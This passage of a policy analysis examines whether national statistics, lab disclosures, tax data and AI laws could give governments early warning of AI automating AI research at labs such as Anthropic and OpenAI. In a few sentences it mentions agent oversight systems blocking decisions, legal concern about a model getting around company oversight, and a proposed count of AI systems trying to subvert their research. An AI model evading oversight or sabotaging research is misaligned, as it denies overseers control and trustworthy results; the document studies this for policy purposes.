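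At 100%, machines would be making more machines without any paid labour, and this self-replication could mean that the supply of workers no longer limits growth. Both of the tracker's measures have been flat or slightly falling. This is useful evidence about factories, but an AI lab could replace all its researchers while the plants that make its chips still employed many technicians.

### How the readings work

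The lab first adjusts each indicator so that a rise points towards transformation, then fits a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019. The fit allows for the way one unusually high year often follows another. Because the true trend is uncertain, the lab then simulates many alternative histories and refits the trend to each. From each refitted trend, it simulates values for the years after 2019, centred on the trend's level in 2010.

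The lab then compares a one-year average of the real data with these simulated values. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and a result from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and the rest are neutral.

If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve indicators would have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so on average 2.4 would be mild or strong. The tracker had five in June and six in July. If the indicators were independent, five or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and six or more about 2%.

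These measures are correlated, however. Output growth and the two kinds of productivity growth tend to rise and fall together, and electricity is part of energy use. The correlation leaves the expected number of high readings at 2.4 but makes several high readings at once more common, so the true chances of a false signal are higher than 7% and 2%.

The choice of 2010 as the centre matters more. Suppose a share stood at 40% in 2010, had been rising by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s, and normally varied around its trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. At that pace, it would reach 44.8% in 2026. That is 2.4 standard deviations above the 2010 level, or about the 99th percentile, so it would count as strong evidence in the tracker even though the share had only continued its existing trend.

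The lab chose this because it regards a persistent rise in the capital share as evidence. That is reasonable for testing Nordhaus's theory, which predicts that the share will climb for decades, but less so for early warning, because the rise began long before AI could do any research. Nordhaus also noted that some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement error.

Both strong readings come from such trends. The lab's notes describe capital's share of income and the share of software and research as continuing their historical rise. Of the other ten indicators, three had mild readings in June and four did in July, while chance would produce two on average. If the indicators were independent, chance would produce three or more mild readings about a third of the time, and four or more about 12% of the time.

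The baseline can also hide a real change. If the same share had fallen by 0.3 points a year from 2010 to 2019 and then risen by 0.3 points a year, it would be at 39.4% in 2026. The tracker would classify that reading as neutral because the share was still below its 2010 level, even though the trend had reversed. The lab could reduce both problems by also publishing each reading against the extended trend.

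### Why the accounts trail the research

The tracker is designed to measure direct economic effects rather than what the lab calls "more leading, speculative indicators". Automating AI research would produce such effects only after many steps. A lab has to automate some of its research, find better methods, train a model with them and release it. Businesses then have to buy the model, reorganise their work around it and produce more.

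Adopting AI can lower measured productivity at first. *Counting AI*, from the US think tank Brookings, describes a J-shaped pattern in which businesses spend on data, training and new routines before they see any extra output. National accounts treat most of this spending as a running cost instead of an investment, so a business can look less productive while it prepares for later gains.

Publication is fairly quick. British figures for the second quarter of 2026 came out on 13 August, about six weeks after the quarter ended, and the first US estimate normally takes about a month. Some of the tracker's series are slower because the Bureau of Economic Analysis values the national stock of equipment and software only once a year. The tracker's one-year averages add further delay. If growth in electricity generation jumped from 2% to 6% and stayed there, the average would reach only 4% after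 six months.

Ordinary variation then makes a small change hard to recognise. If productivity growth varies by s percentage points from year to year, and AI raises its average by d points, a rough rule for how long the rise takes to stand out is

years needed = (2 × s / d)²

With s at 1 point, a rise of half a point would take 16 years to confirm, while a rise of 2 points would take one year. The rule assumes that the years are independent and the old average is known exactly. National productivity figures would therefore show an explosion soon after it reached the wider economy, but would be very slow to show the beginning of one.

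In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find little effect of AI on overall U.S. productivity so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that came before generative AI spread. The paper was mostly completed in June, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code.

Figures for single industries show more than figures for the whole economy. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the US information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Britain's economy grew by 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, and information and communications contributed almost half of that growth, according to Reuters'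 *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026).

These figures are worth watching, but they can rise as easily from sales of AI as from its use in research. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that produce AI models already account for a noticeable part of the US software industry's output. If a lab doubled its sales without hiring anyone, its measured productivity would roughly double, even if people still did all its research.

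### Research enters GDP at cost

A lab's research appears in GDP before anyone uses the results, because national accounts treat research as investment. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2024) puts business research at $727.0 billion for 2023, up 7% from $678.2 billion in 2022. This estimate was available in October 2024, eleven months before the full BERD Survey tables for 2023, so it probably relied partly on extrapolation. NCSES later reported growth of 4.4%.

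Even a prompt and accurate figure would not show that research had become more productive. Companies do much of their research for themselves, so it has no market price, and statisticians usually value it by adding up what it cost.

Suppose a lab spends $500 million a year and makes ten useful discoveries. If AI agents help it make twenty the next year on the same budget, the accounts still show $500 million of research. If the lab instead replaces $50 million of wages with $5 million of compute and still makes ten discoveries, its recorded research investment falls to $455 million, so automation would look like a cut in research.

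Adjusting for prices could in principle fix this:

real research investment = research spending / price index for research

If each discovery cost half as much as before, a perfect price index would fall by half, and real investment from the same spending would double. But nobody observes the price of a discovery, and discoveries differ too much to count. An index built from wages and equipment prices would miss the improvement. Brookings describes the same problem for AI models, where the accounts understate real output if a company doubles what a model can do at no extra recorded cost.

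Brookings suggests using benchmark scores to adjust software prices for quality. Faster AI progress would then appear as faster-falling prices and higher real output. That could make GDP more accurate, but the benchmark scores themselves would be simpler to use for early warning, and they are available much sooner.

### Do interest rates look ahead?

The tracker has one indicator that could move before the economy does, the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after inflation. It depends partly on what people expect to happen. The tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, which comes from market prices and is available every trading day.

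The argument comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher rate. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. A simple version of the standard formula is

r = δ + θ × g + x

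where r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ measures how much people want to even out their consumption over time, and x is the yearly risk of extinction.

Suppose δ is 1%, θ is 1, and nobody expects extinction. With expected growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If investors became certain that growth would jump to 10% in five years, the ten-year rate would be the average of five years at 3% and five at 11%, or 7%. If they gave that a 25% chance, the rate would be about 4%.

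When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They said that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating the chance that it would. A government relying on interest rates would need other evidence to decide which explanation was right.

Economists also dispute whether rates should rise at all. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarises a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This could happen if, for example, people who fear losing their wages put more money into safe assets. An earlier post on the same blog, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that growth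 can take different forms. If it brought new medical treatments, for example, people might save more now to afford them later.

A rise in rates can also have other causes. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI labour once it arrives. In his model, households compete for wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. More ordinary causes include government borrowing, central bank policy and borrowing by companies to build data centres, which could push up rates even if AI later disappointed them.

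Market reactions have been hard to reconcile with the simple argument. Research summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple argument, this would mean investors had either lowered their expectations of growth or become less worried about extinction.

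The move from neutral to mild in July is therefore weak evidence. Interest rates may reflect expected economic growth, but investors know little more than the public about what happens inside a lab. If investors learned from a company's announcement that AI was doing most of its research, a government could learn this from the same announcement.

### Would new accounts isolate AI research?

The current international standard for national accounts, the System of National Accounts 2008, counts software and research as assets but does not mention AI. A 2025 revision treats AI as a type of software that countries can show separately. Coyle and Poquiz, two Cambridge economists, still expect signs of transformation to be hard to see in current statistics, and want more detailed figures based on tasks and outcomes.

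A separate line for AI software would show how much a country invests in AI systems, but it would combine a lab's models with a bank's fraud detector. If statisticians valued these systems at cost, the line would also have the same weakness as the research figures.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is developing a thematic account of AI, which rearranges and extends national accounts data to measure AI's contribution to the British economy. A lab's research would be one small part of what it measures. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, published in September 2026, sets out the approach and identifies categories of products relevant to AI. The work does not yet count as official statistics.

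The ONS lists residency and ownership among the unsolved problems, and these matter a lot for frontier labs. If Google DeepMind's staff in London develop a model that its American parent company owns, British accounts might record an export of research services instead of an investment in AI. A change in who owned the model could alter the figures even if the research stayed the same.

The ONS's work on data centres has similar gaps. According to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*, the new investment measure leaves out cooling systems, power distribution equipment and server racks. It also misses spending by property companies that own data centres, because the ONS classifies them under real estate.

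Brookings has proposed that the United States build satellite accounts, which supplement the main accounts and can use different definitions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has already produced one for the digital economy. The proposal includes a separate tag for research spending on AI algorithms and large-scale data preparation. This tag would come closest to isolating AI research, but it would measure how much companies spend on research about AI, which the BERD Survey already tries to do. It would not measure how much of that research AI performs.

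Another part of the Brookings proposal could be more useful. It would have the accounts record AI services as an input to production even when a company supplies them to itself, as they do legal or computing services. For a lab, that would mean valuing its internal inference. If statisticians published that value separately for AI research, a rise relative to researchers' wages would be a fairly direct sign of automation. However, there are so few labs that the Census Bureau's confidentiality rules might prevent publication.

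Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index, which would give faster results. AI companies already count the tokens (small pieces of text) their models process. They would report these counts in a common unit, broken down by the customer's industry and region, without identifying anyone. Unlike BTOS, the index would distinguish a business that used AI once from one that used it all day.

As Brookings describes it, the index covers AI use across the economy, and it is not clear that a lab's use of its own models would count. Even if it did, a single total could hide growth in that use. Suppose customers use 100 trillion tokens a month and labs use 10 trillion for their own research. If the labs' use rose fivefold while customers' use stayed the same, the total would rise by 36%, which could easily be mistaken for growing customer demand. A separate row for the labs' own research would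 show the fivefold increase, but each lab would have to record its internal use separately from its customers' and agree to report it.

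## Which company records would show it directly, and can governments collect them?

Anthropic and OpenAI record how much AI their researchers use and publish some of this data. The figures come out quickly and describe what AI does inside a lab, which no official statistic covers. But each company decides what to count and when to publish. Governments could require such reports, and a few laws already address labs' internal use of AI, but only loosely.

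### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development in August. "Led" means roughly that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July for the estimate and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on Epoch AI's scale.

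The index covers much more than code, and its figures come out quickly. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the August figure on 17 September, less than three weeks after the month ended.

The index's main weakness is that it relies on a Claude model's ratings. If Anthropic switched to a newer model that gave more generous ratings, the index would rise even if nobody had changed how they worked. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a fixed sample of tasks, and by rating earlier months again with each new model. The task list also dates from July, so it leaves out any work that AI had already made unnecessary by then.

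Even a perfect index of this kind would not measure acceleration. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work would take without AI. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else got faster, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about 1.35 times. If people also did the 64% or so rated as collaboration twice as fast, the speed-up would be about 2.4 times.

Anthropic published two other measures with the index. The first covers the oversight of agents. In August, the company's systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The second is how the company divided its compute between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. One week is a short sample, because a large training run could start or finish in that time.

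### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mostly measures how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays (about 25 hours) for every workday of human labour. That is roughly one agent running around the clock, on average, for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total. But agents can spend hours on a slow test or a dead end, so their running time is a poor guide to how much human labour they replace.

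OpenAI also prices this use. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The November figure of $2,400 a day is four times the August median. The average salary of the OpenAI research scientists in the visa filings is about $1,450 per working day, so the typical researcher may now use AI with a list price well above their base pay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

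This spending shows that researchers use AI heavily, but not that they get proportionally more done, because they might be running ten agents on a problem that needs one. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" also includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The agents' tasks are a better clue to where people are still needed. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's task list. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, code, technical help and the monitoring of runs had all grown, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Plans are much shorter than programs, so a count of text would understate AI's role in planning, though probably not by enough to change that conclusion.

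OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) adds measures of how researchers spend their time and of agent use relative to labour costs. Its best-known result is that agents working unaided completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In the September report, an AI classifier had judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI had left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

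The success rate depends on which tasks researchers hand over. Agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but only 25% of the coding tasks for systems that serve models. If agents did only these two kinds of task, and the share of checks grew from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The rate could also stay flat while agents improve, if researchers give them harder problems.

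The effect on speed may also be modest. Suppose two- to four-hour tasks take up 30% of a researcher's time, agents save all the time on the ones they complete, and failed attempts waste no time. The researcher would then have worked 1.07 times as fast as without agents in March, and 1.16 times as fast in October. The doubling is good evidence that agents have become more capable, but weak evidence of how much faster OpenAI is improving its models.

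### Records of acceleration itself

The most direct record of acceleration is a lab's log of its models' test scores and training compute, including those of unreleased models. METR had access to such data at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The internal models' scores make that argument hard to defend. He reports that METR's estimate of a doubling has an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

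Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. So the records that would help a government most are also among the ones a lab has most reason to keep secret.

Staff surveys are easier to publish but provide much weaker evidence. In its May review, METR concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

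It is also hard to convert a staff productivity gain into a rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding. Models improve through better software and through more training compute, so

growth in capability = growth from software + growth from compute

If total growth doubles while growth from compute stays the same, software has to improve more than twice as fast:

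required software speed-up = 2 + (growth from compute / growth from software)

This gives 3 if the two sources used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and that σ is 1. Under these assumptions, software progress depends on the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

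Cotra's estimate lies between Redwood Research's guess of 5 and Anthropic's of around 40. She notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain from internal models at about 12 times. The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, a software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times would require researchers to work only about 4 to 5 times as fast, instead of 6 to 9. A government that collected only survey answers would have to choose between such assumptions, but with the internal test scores it could measure progress directly.

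### Four measures close to ordinary statistics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Four of them resemble figures that statistical agencies already collect.

Software would classify what researchers do on their screens, and the company would report the mean and median percentage of time spent on each kind of activity. Chan and colleagues separate primary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, from work with AI, such as instructing agents and reviewing their output. A shift from primary research to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and a new company priority could change how researchers spend their time even if AI did no more than before.

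The headcount measure covers the number and seniority of AI researchers in each team. It excludes sales and legal staff, and engineers who build products on top of existing models. Companies would also report how widely researchers' performance varies, using salaries, compute budgets or code contributions as a rough guide. A widening gap between researchers could mean that AI greatly increases the output of those who use it best, or that a lab paid very large sums to recruit a few top people.

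A lab would report how much compute it used for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for internal inference and for customers. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers, 10 to run agents for its own staff and 50 for everything else. The ratio of internal inference to customer use is then 25%. If the whole company doubles in size, the ratio stays the same. If the lab moves 10 units from customers to its own agents, the ratio rises to 67%, although total compute hasn't changed. If customer use instead fell by a quarter, the ratio would rise only to 33%.

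OpenAI has published an example of a shift that a total would hide. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%, so the shift would probably not have been noticeable in the data centre's electricity use.

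The last of the four is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

Total spending includes labour, compute and all other costs. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the share together with how compute is divided, to distinguish spending on agents from spending on larger training runs.

| Measure | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity | What else could change it |
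|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Moderate: needs new software and raises privacy concerns | Low to moderate | New company priorities |
| Headcount and pay | Moderate to high: personnel departments have most of the data | Moderate to high | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy |
| Division of compute | Moderate to high: labs track compute closely but would have to classify its uses | High | More efficient software, customer demand |
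| Capital share | High: ordinary accounting | Moderate | Larger training runs, compute prices, waste |

The capital share is the easiest of these records to collect but probably the least informative, since heavy use of AI might change it by only a couple of percentage points. A breakdown of compute by purpose is more useful because it shows internal inference separately.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry totals. They consider the division of compute and the capital share promising measures for such reporting. They add two that no statistical agency collects: how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research they are working on. They leave time use and headcount for the companies and outside researchers to track.

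They also warn that many of the measures record automation only after it has happened. By the time the figures look worrying, governments may have much less room to act. Tests of AI's research skills can give earlier notice, but nobody can reliably predict from a test score how much research AI will do in practice.

### Would better figures settle the argument?

*When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), CSET's report on its July 2025 workshop, warned that new evidence might not settle the experts' disagreement about how automation will proceed, because both sides could explain much of the same data.

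The share of research tasks done by AI is not enough to show whether automation will lead to explosive progress or be held back by bottlenecks. Suppose a lab reported that AI did 80% of its research tasks but that its models were improving no faster. Someone who expects bottlenecks would see this as confirmation that the remaining 20% limits progress, while someone who expects an explosion would reply that progress will speed up sharply once AI learns those tasks too. It would help more to know whether the remaining 20% was shrinking from quarter to quarter, and whether researchers were waiting for compute or for each other.

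The response to METR's assessment suggests that good evidence can still change minds. The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward mainly because of the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because he had already expected rapid acceleration. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the workshop's dispute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. CSET concluded that better indicators were worth having even if they did not produce agreement.

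### What a listed lab has to disclose

By early November 2026, Anthropic had published the registration statement for its planned share sale. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such documents, so statements in them carry more weight than a blog post. Cotra quotes the company as writing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

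The threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that automation is plausibly the cause, rather than, for example, faster growth in compute. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The filing also contains figures on automation and compute. Infobae reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Fortune reports about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. None of these figures isolates research automation, because code volume can grow much faster than useful research, and the commitments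 include the computing that Anthropic needs to serve customers.

Regular reporting after a company lists its shares would be more useful than the one-off filing. US accounting rules require companies to disclose total research and development expense, and annual reports normally give the number of employees. Quarterly reports are generally due within 40 to 45 days of the end of the quarter, compared with about 21 months for the BERD Survey.

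Listed US companies will have to break down their main expense lines into components, including employee compensation and depreciation, starting with annual reports for 2027 and quarterly reports from 2028. If a lab reports $10 billion of research expense and $2 billion of that is pay, compute can be at most 80% of the total. The share is probably somewhat lower, because the other $8 billion also includes offices and data.

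Share awards could distort this estimate. Many start-ups give staff shares that count as an expense only once the company goes public. If that added $4 billion to pay in one year, the upper limit for compute's share would fall from 80% to 57%, even if the research had not changed. An analyst would need to subtract share awards from pay before looking for automation.

Investors also have little use for some of the information a government needs. Accounting rules do not require a company to report internal inference separately from training, or to report the finances of a lab it owns separately from its own. Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes Google DeepMind's costs in its own accounts, for example. A lab that stays private files no quarterly reports.

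### Statistical surveys and tax returns

The Census Bureau could add questions about internal inference to the BERD Survey, which companies must already answer. The White House's budget office normally has to approve new questions under the Paperwork Reduction Act, after two rounds of public comment. The Act applies to questions put to ten or more people or companies. The government's rules presume that any survey of all or most of an industry meets that threshold, even if the industry is smaller, so the Act could cover a survey of only five labs.

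The law that requires companies to answer a Census Bureau survey also prevents the Bureau from using their answers for anything but statistics. If one lab reported that its agents had taken over nearly all its research, the Bureau could not pass that on to a regulator. Any warning would have to come from a published total, after the usual delay.

Other agencies have broader powers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that train the largest models, using a law meant to protect the defence industry's supply base. The reports would have covered training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never completed the rule. The proposal is still a useful precedent because it would have given this information to officials who could act on it.

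Chan and colleagues point out that companies already track research spending for tax purposes, and that standard tax definitions could make their figures easier to compare. The US research tax credit already collects nearly what is needed, because companies that claim it report research wages and the cost of renting computers for research on separate lines. A lab that claims the credit and rents all its compute would already report most of the data needed to calculate its capital share.

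The US research tax credit does not cover chips that a lab owns, because it excludes equipment that companies depreciate. If a lab switched from renting chips to buying them, the computing costs it claimed would fall even if it used just as much computing. The credit also covers only research done in the United States, and large companies often file in October of the following year. The tax authority can share some of this information with the Census Bureau, but both must keep it confidential. Tax records would be good for checking what labs report elsewhere, but they arrive too late to provide the first warning.

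### What the AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to requiring reports on research automation. According to Chan and colleagues, a large developer must explain how it manages the risk of catastrophe from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

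The Act requires labs to report on risk, but not on how much of their research is automated. A lab could comply fully by explaining that it monitors its agents and considers the danger low, whether those agents did 5% of its research or 95%. The quarterly summaries would still be a natural place to add a few numbers on automation, since the schedule and the recipient already exist.

| Route | What it requires on internal AI use or research automation | What it leaves out |
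|---|---|---|
| California's Act | A published approach to catastrophic risk from internal use, and regular summaries of risk assessments to the state | How much research AI does |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same framework as California's, with a new state oversight office and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents; due to apply from January 2027 | How much research AI does |
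| EU code of practice | Companies that sign must consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they assess its risks, and report the assessment to the EU's AI Office | How far the company uses that ability itself |
| US framework of June 2026 | Nothing in the order itself; companies may give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Records of research, and models that a lab only uses internally |

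The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which many labs had stopped publishing by 2024. Those figures would help to test whether faster progress came from larger training runs, a check METR did at Anthropic.

The US framework depends on a model's release date, which is a poor trigger for detecting automated AI research. A lab could use a new model for its own research for months before offering it to customers, and research would speed up during those months. According to Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works.

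Congress could also demand records directly. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might produce the evidence METR had to leave out, but it would cover only one company on one date. To see whether research was speeding up, Congress would have to repeat the subpoena or pass a law requiring regular reports.

Some labs say they would accept such a law. OpenAI writes that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to monitor measures such as the 26% figure. But a company can cancel a voluntary arrangement when the results become awkward, and neither plan would cover a lab that publishes nothing.

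### Objections to compulsory reporting

Cost is the weakest objection, at least for large labs. They already track compute closely because it is expensive, and OpenAI produced two detailed reports within three months. Time-tracking software would be more of a burden, mainly because staff may not want an AI system watching their screens. A government could start with compute and pay instead. A spending threshold would exempt small companies, although it would have to include spending on compute as well as pay.

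Secrecy is a more serious concern, because the way a lab divides its compute could reveal to a rival that it had found a promising new training method. Confidential reporting reduces this risk, but a government database of every lab's compute would be an obvious target for spies. Even published industry totals could reveal individual figures, since there are so few labs. Officials could instead publish a rough growth rate once or twice a year and keep the detailed figures confidential, which would tell the public less but still give the government early warning.

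Labs might also manipulate the figures. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company about to sell shares might exaggerate it. Labs could also honestly disagree about how to classify compute. When an agent runs an experiment, a lab could count the agent's own compute as internal inference or as part of the experiment. If the agent used 10 units and the experiment used 90, the lab could report either 10 units of internal inference or none.

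Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check the results, or collect the data themselves by a standard method. An auditor could draw a random sample of computing jobs and reclassify them. Auditors would not catch every error, but a lab would struggle to keep false figures consistent with its cloud bills, tax returns and accounts over several years. Penalties for false reports would matter more than precise definitions.

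Definitions would still need attention because they go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold, which referred to fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The current version compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. OpenAI's policy uses the way its researchers worked in 2024 as a baseline, and compares the effect of its models with that of giving each researcher a capable mid-career assistant. That comparison will get harder each year as staff forget how they worked in 2024 and are joined by others who never worked that way.

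Reporting hours of human work, chip-hours and dollars would help, because these will mean much the same in 2028 as they do now, whereas the meaning of "AI-led" may change. Labs could also keep the underlying records for several years, so that officials could recalculate old figures whenever a definition changed. In METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic and its assessors looked at much of the same private data but still disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early warning threshold. Officials would probably have similar disagreements, but they would at least be using the same figures.

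## How much warning would the existing statistics give?

Few companies have to report how much of their research AI does, so for now a government would have to look for signs of automation in the statistics it already collects. Suppose that research automation at the leading labs began to rise quickly in February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, and that every agency kept to its usual timetable.

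### One case through every series

The table lists the series in order of release. The signal sizes come from the worked examples in earlier sections.

| Series | First period affected | Likely release | Signal against normal variation | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on arXiv (not official) | February 2026 | 1 March 2026 | Small, because labs choose what to publish | Cheaper writing |
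| Monthly household survey | February 2026 | Early March 2026 | Lost in the noise: too few researchers in the sample | Sampling error |
| Taiwan's exports | February 2026 | About 9 March 2026 | An extra 100,000 accelerators would be about 6% of a month's exports, which grew 59% in a year | Customer demand, higher prices |
| BTOS | Two weeks to 22 February 2026 | About 12 March 2026 | None: a lab already answers "yes" | A reworded question |
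| US trade report | February 2026 | Early April 2026 | The same accelerators would cost $5.7 billion; computer imports rose by $6.9 billion between June and July | Customer demand, stockpiling |
| US electricity sales | February 2026 | Late April 2026 | A whole month's imported accelerators would use about 0.2% of US electricity | Weather, new data centres for customers |
| GDP and productivity | January–March 2026 | End of April 2026 | A half-point rise in productivity growth would take about 16 years to confirm | Higher sales of AI |
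| Visa filings | January–March 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | Large, but it looks like ordinary hiring | Company growth, visa policy |
| Payroll-tax counts | January–March 2026 | About September 2026 | None if a lab replaces researchers with other staff | A share sale that raises recorded pay |
| Occupational wage survey | May 2026 | May 2027 | At most 1.4% of research scientists, against a standard error of 3.7% | Employers reclassifying jobs |
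| Patents | Applications filed in February 2026 | August 2027; mid-2028 in WIPO's count | A few applications per lab | One company filing in bulk |
| BERD Survey | 2026 | About September 2028 | Doubled AI research would add about one ordinary year's growth | A general AI spending boom |

Eight of the twelve series would have come out by mid-May. Anthropic did not publish its own figure for February until 17 September, at least four months after several of the official series would have come out.

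Some of these series rose sharply in 2026, notably computer imports and the labs' visa filings. But imports of computers and parts had already nearly doubled during 2025, so an analyst looking at the February figures would have seen a boom continuing and no sign that AI had started to take over research.

### How far automation could get in the meantime

A share that climbs from near zero towards 100% often follows an S-shaped curve, which is slow at both ends and fast in the middle. Taking log-odds turns that curve into a straight line:

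log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of research that Claude leads. At 1% the log-odds are −4.60, and at 26% they are −1.05. If Anthropic's share rose from 1% in February to 26% in August, then

monthly rise = (4.60 − 1.05) / 6 = 0.59

The log-odds are 0 at a share of 50% and 2.20 at 90%, so on the same line

time from 26% to 50% = 1.05 / 0.59 = 1.8 months

time from 26% to 90% = (1.05 + 2.20) / 0.59 = 5.5 months

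Claude would lead half of Anthropic's research by October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027. The BERD Survey for 2026 would come out about 19 months later.

This calculation is only an illustration, because a straight line fits any two points and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. The starting point is also uncertain, because IT之家 gives the February share only as below 1%. If it was 0.5%, the line would be steeper and would reach 50% in 1.5 months and 90% in 4.6 months.

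Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated a slower timeline from Anthropic's data. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Even on this timeline, the BERD Survey for 2025, the year before the supposed take-off, would probably still be unpublished in mid-2027.

In the illustration, waiting for confirmation also means acting later: if an analyst noticed something odd when the share was 26% and waited two months to be sure, the share would by then have risen to about 53%.

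### How big the signal would be in business research

AI made up 5.4% of US business research spending in 2022. If companies doubled their spending on AI research and changed nothing else, the total would rise by 5.4%. Total spending grew by about 12% in 2021, 15% in 2022, 4% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, so that increase would look like an ordinary year's growth. AI's share was 9% in 2023, and doubling AI spending from that level would add 9% to the total, still within the range of those four years.

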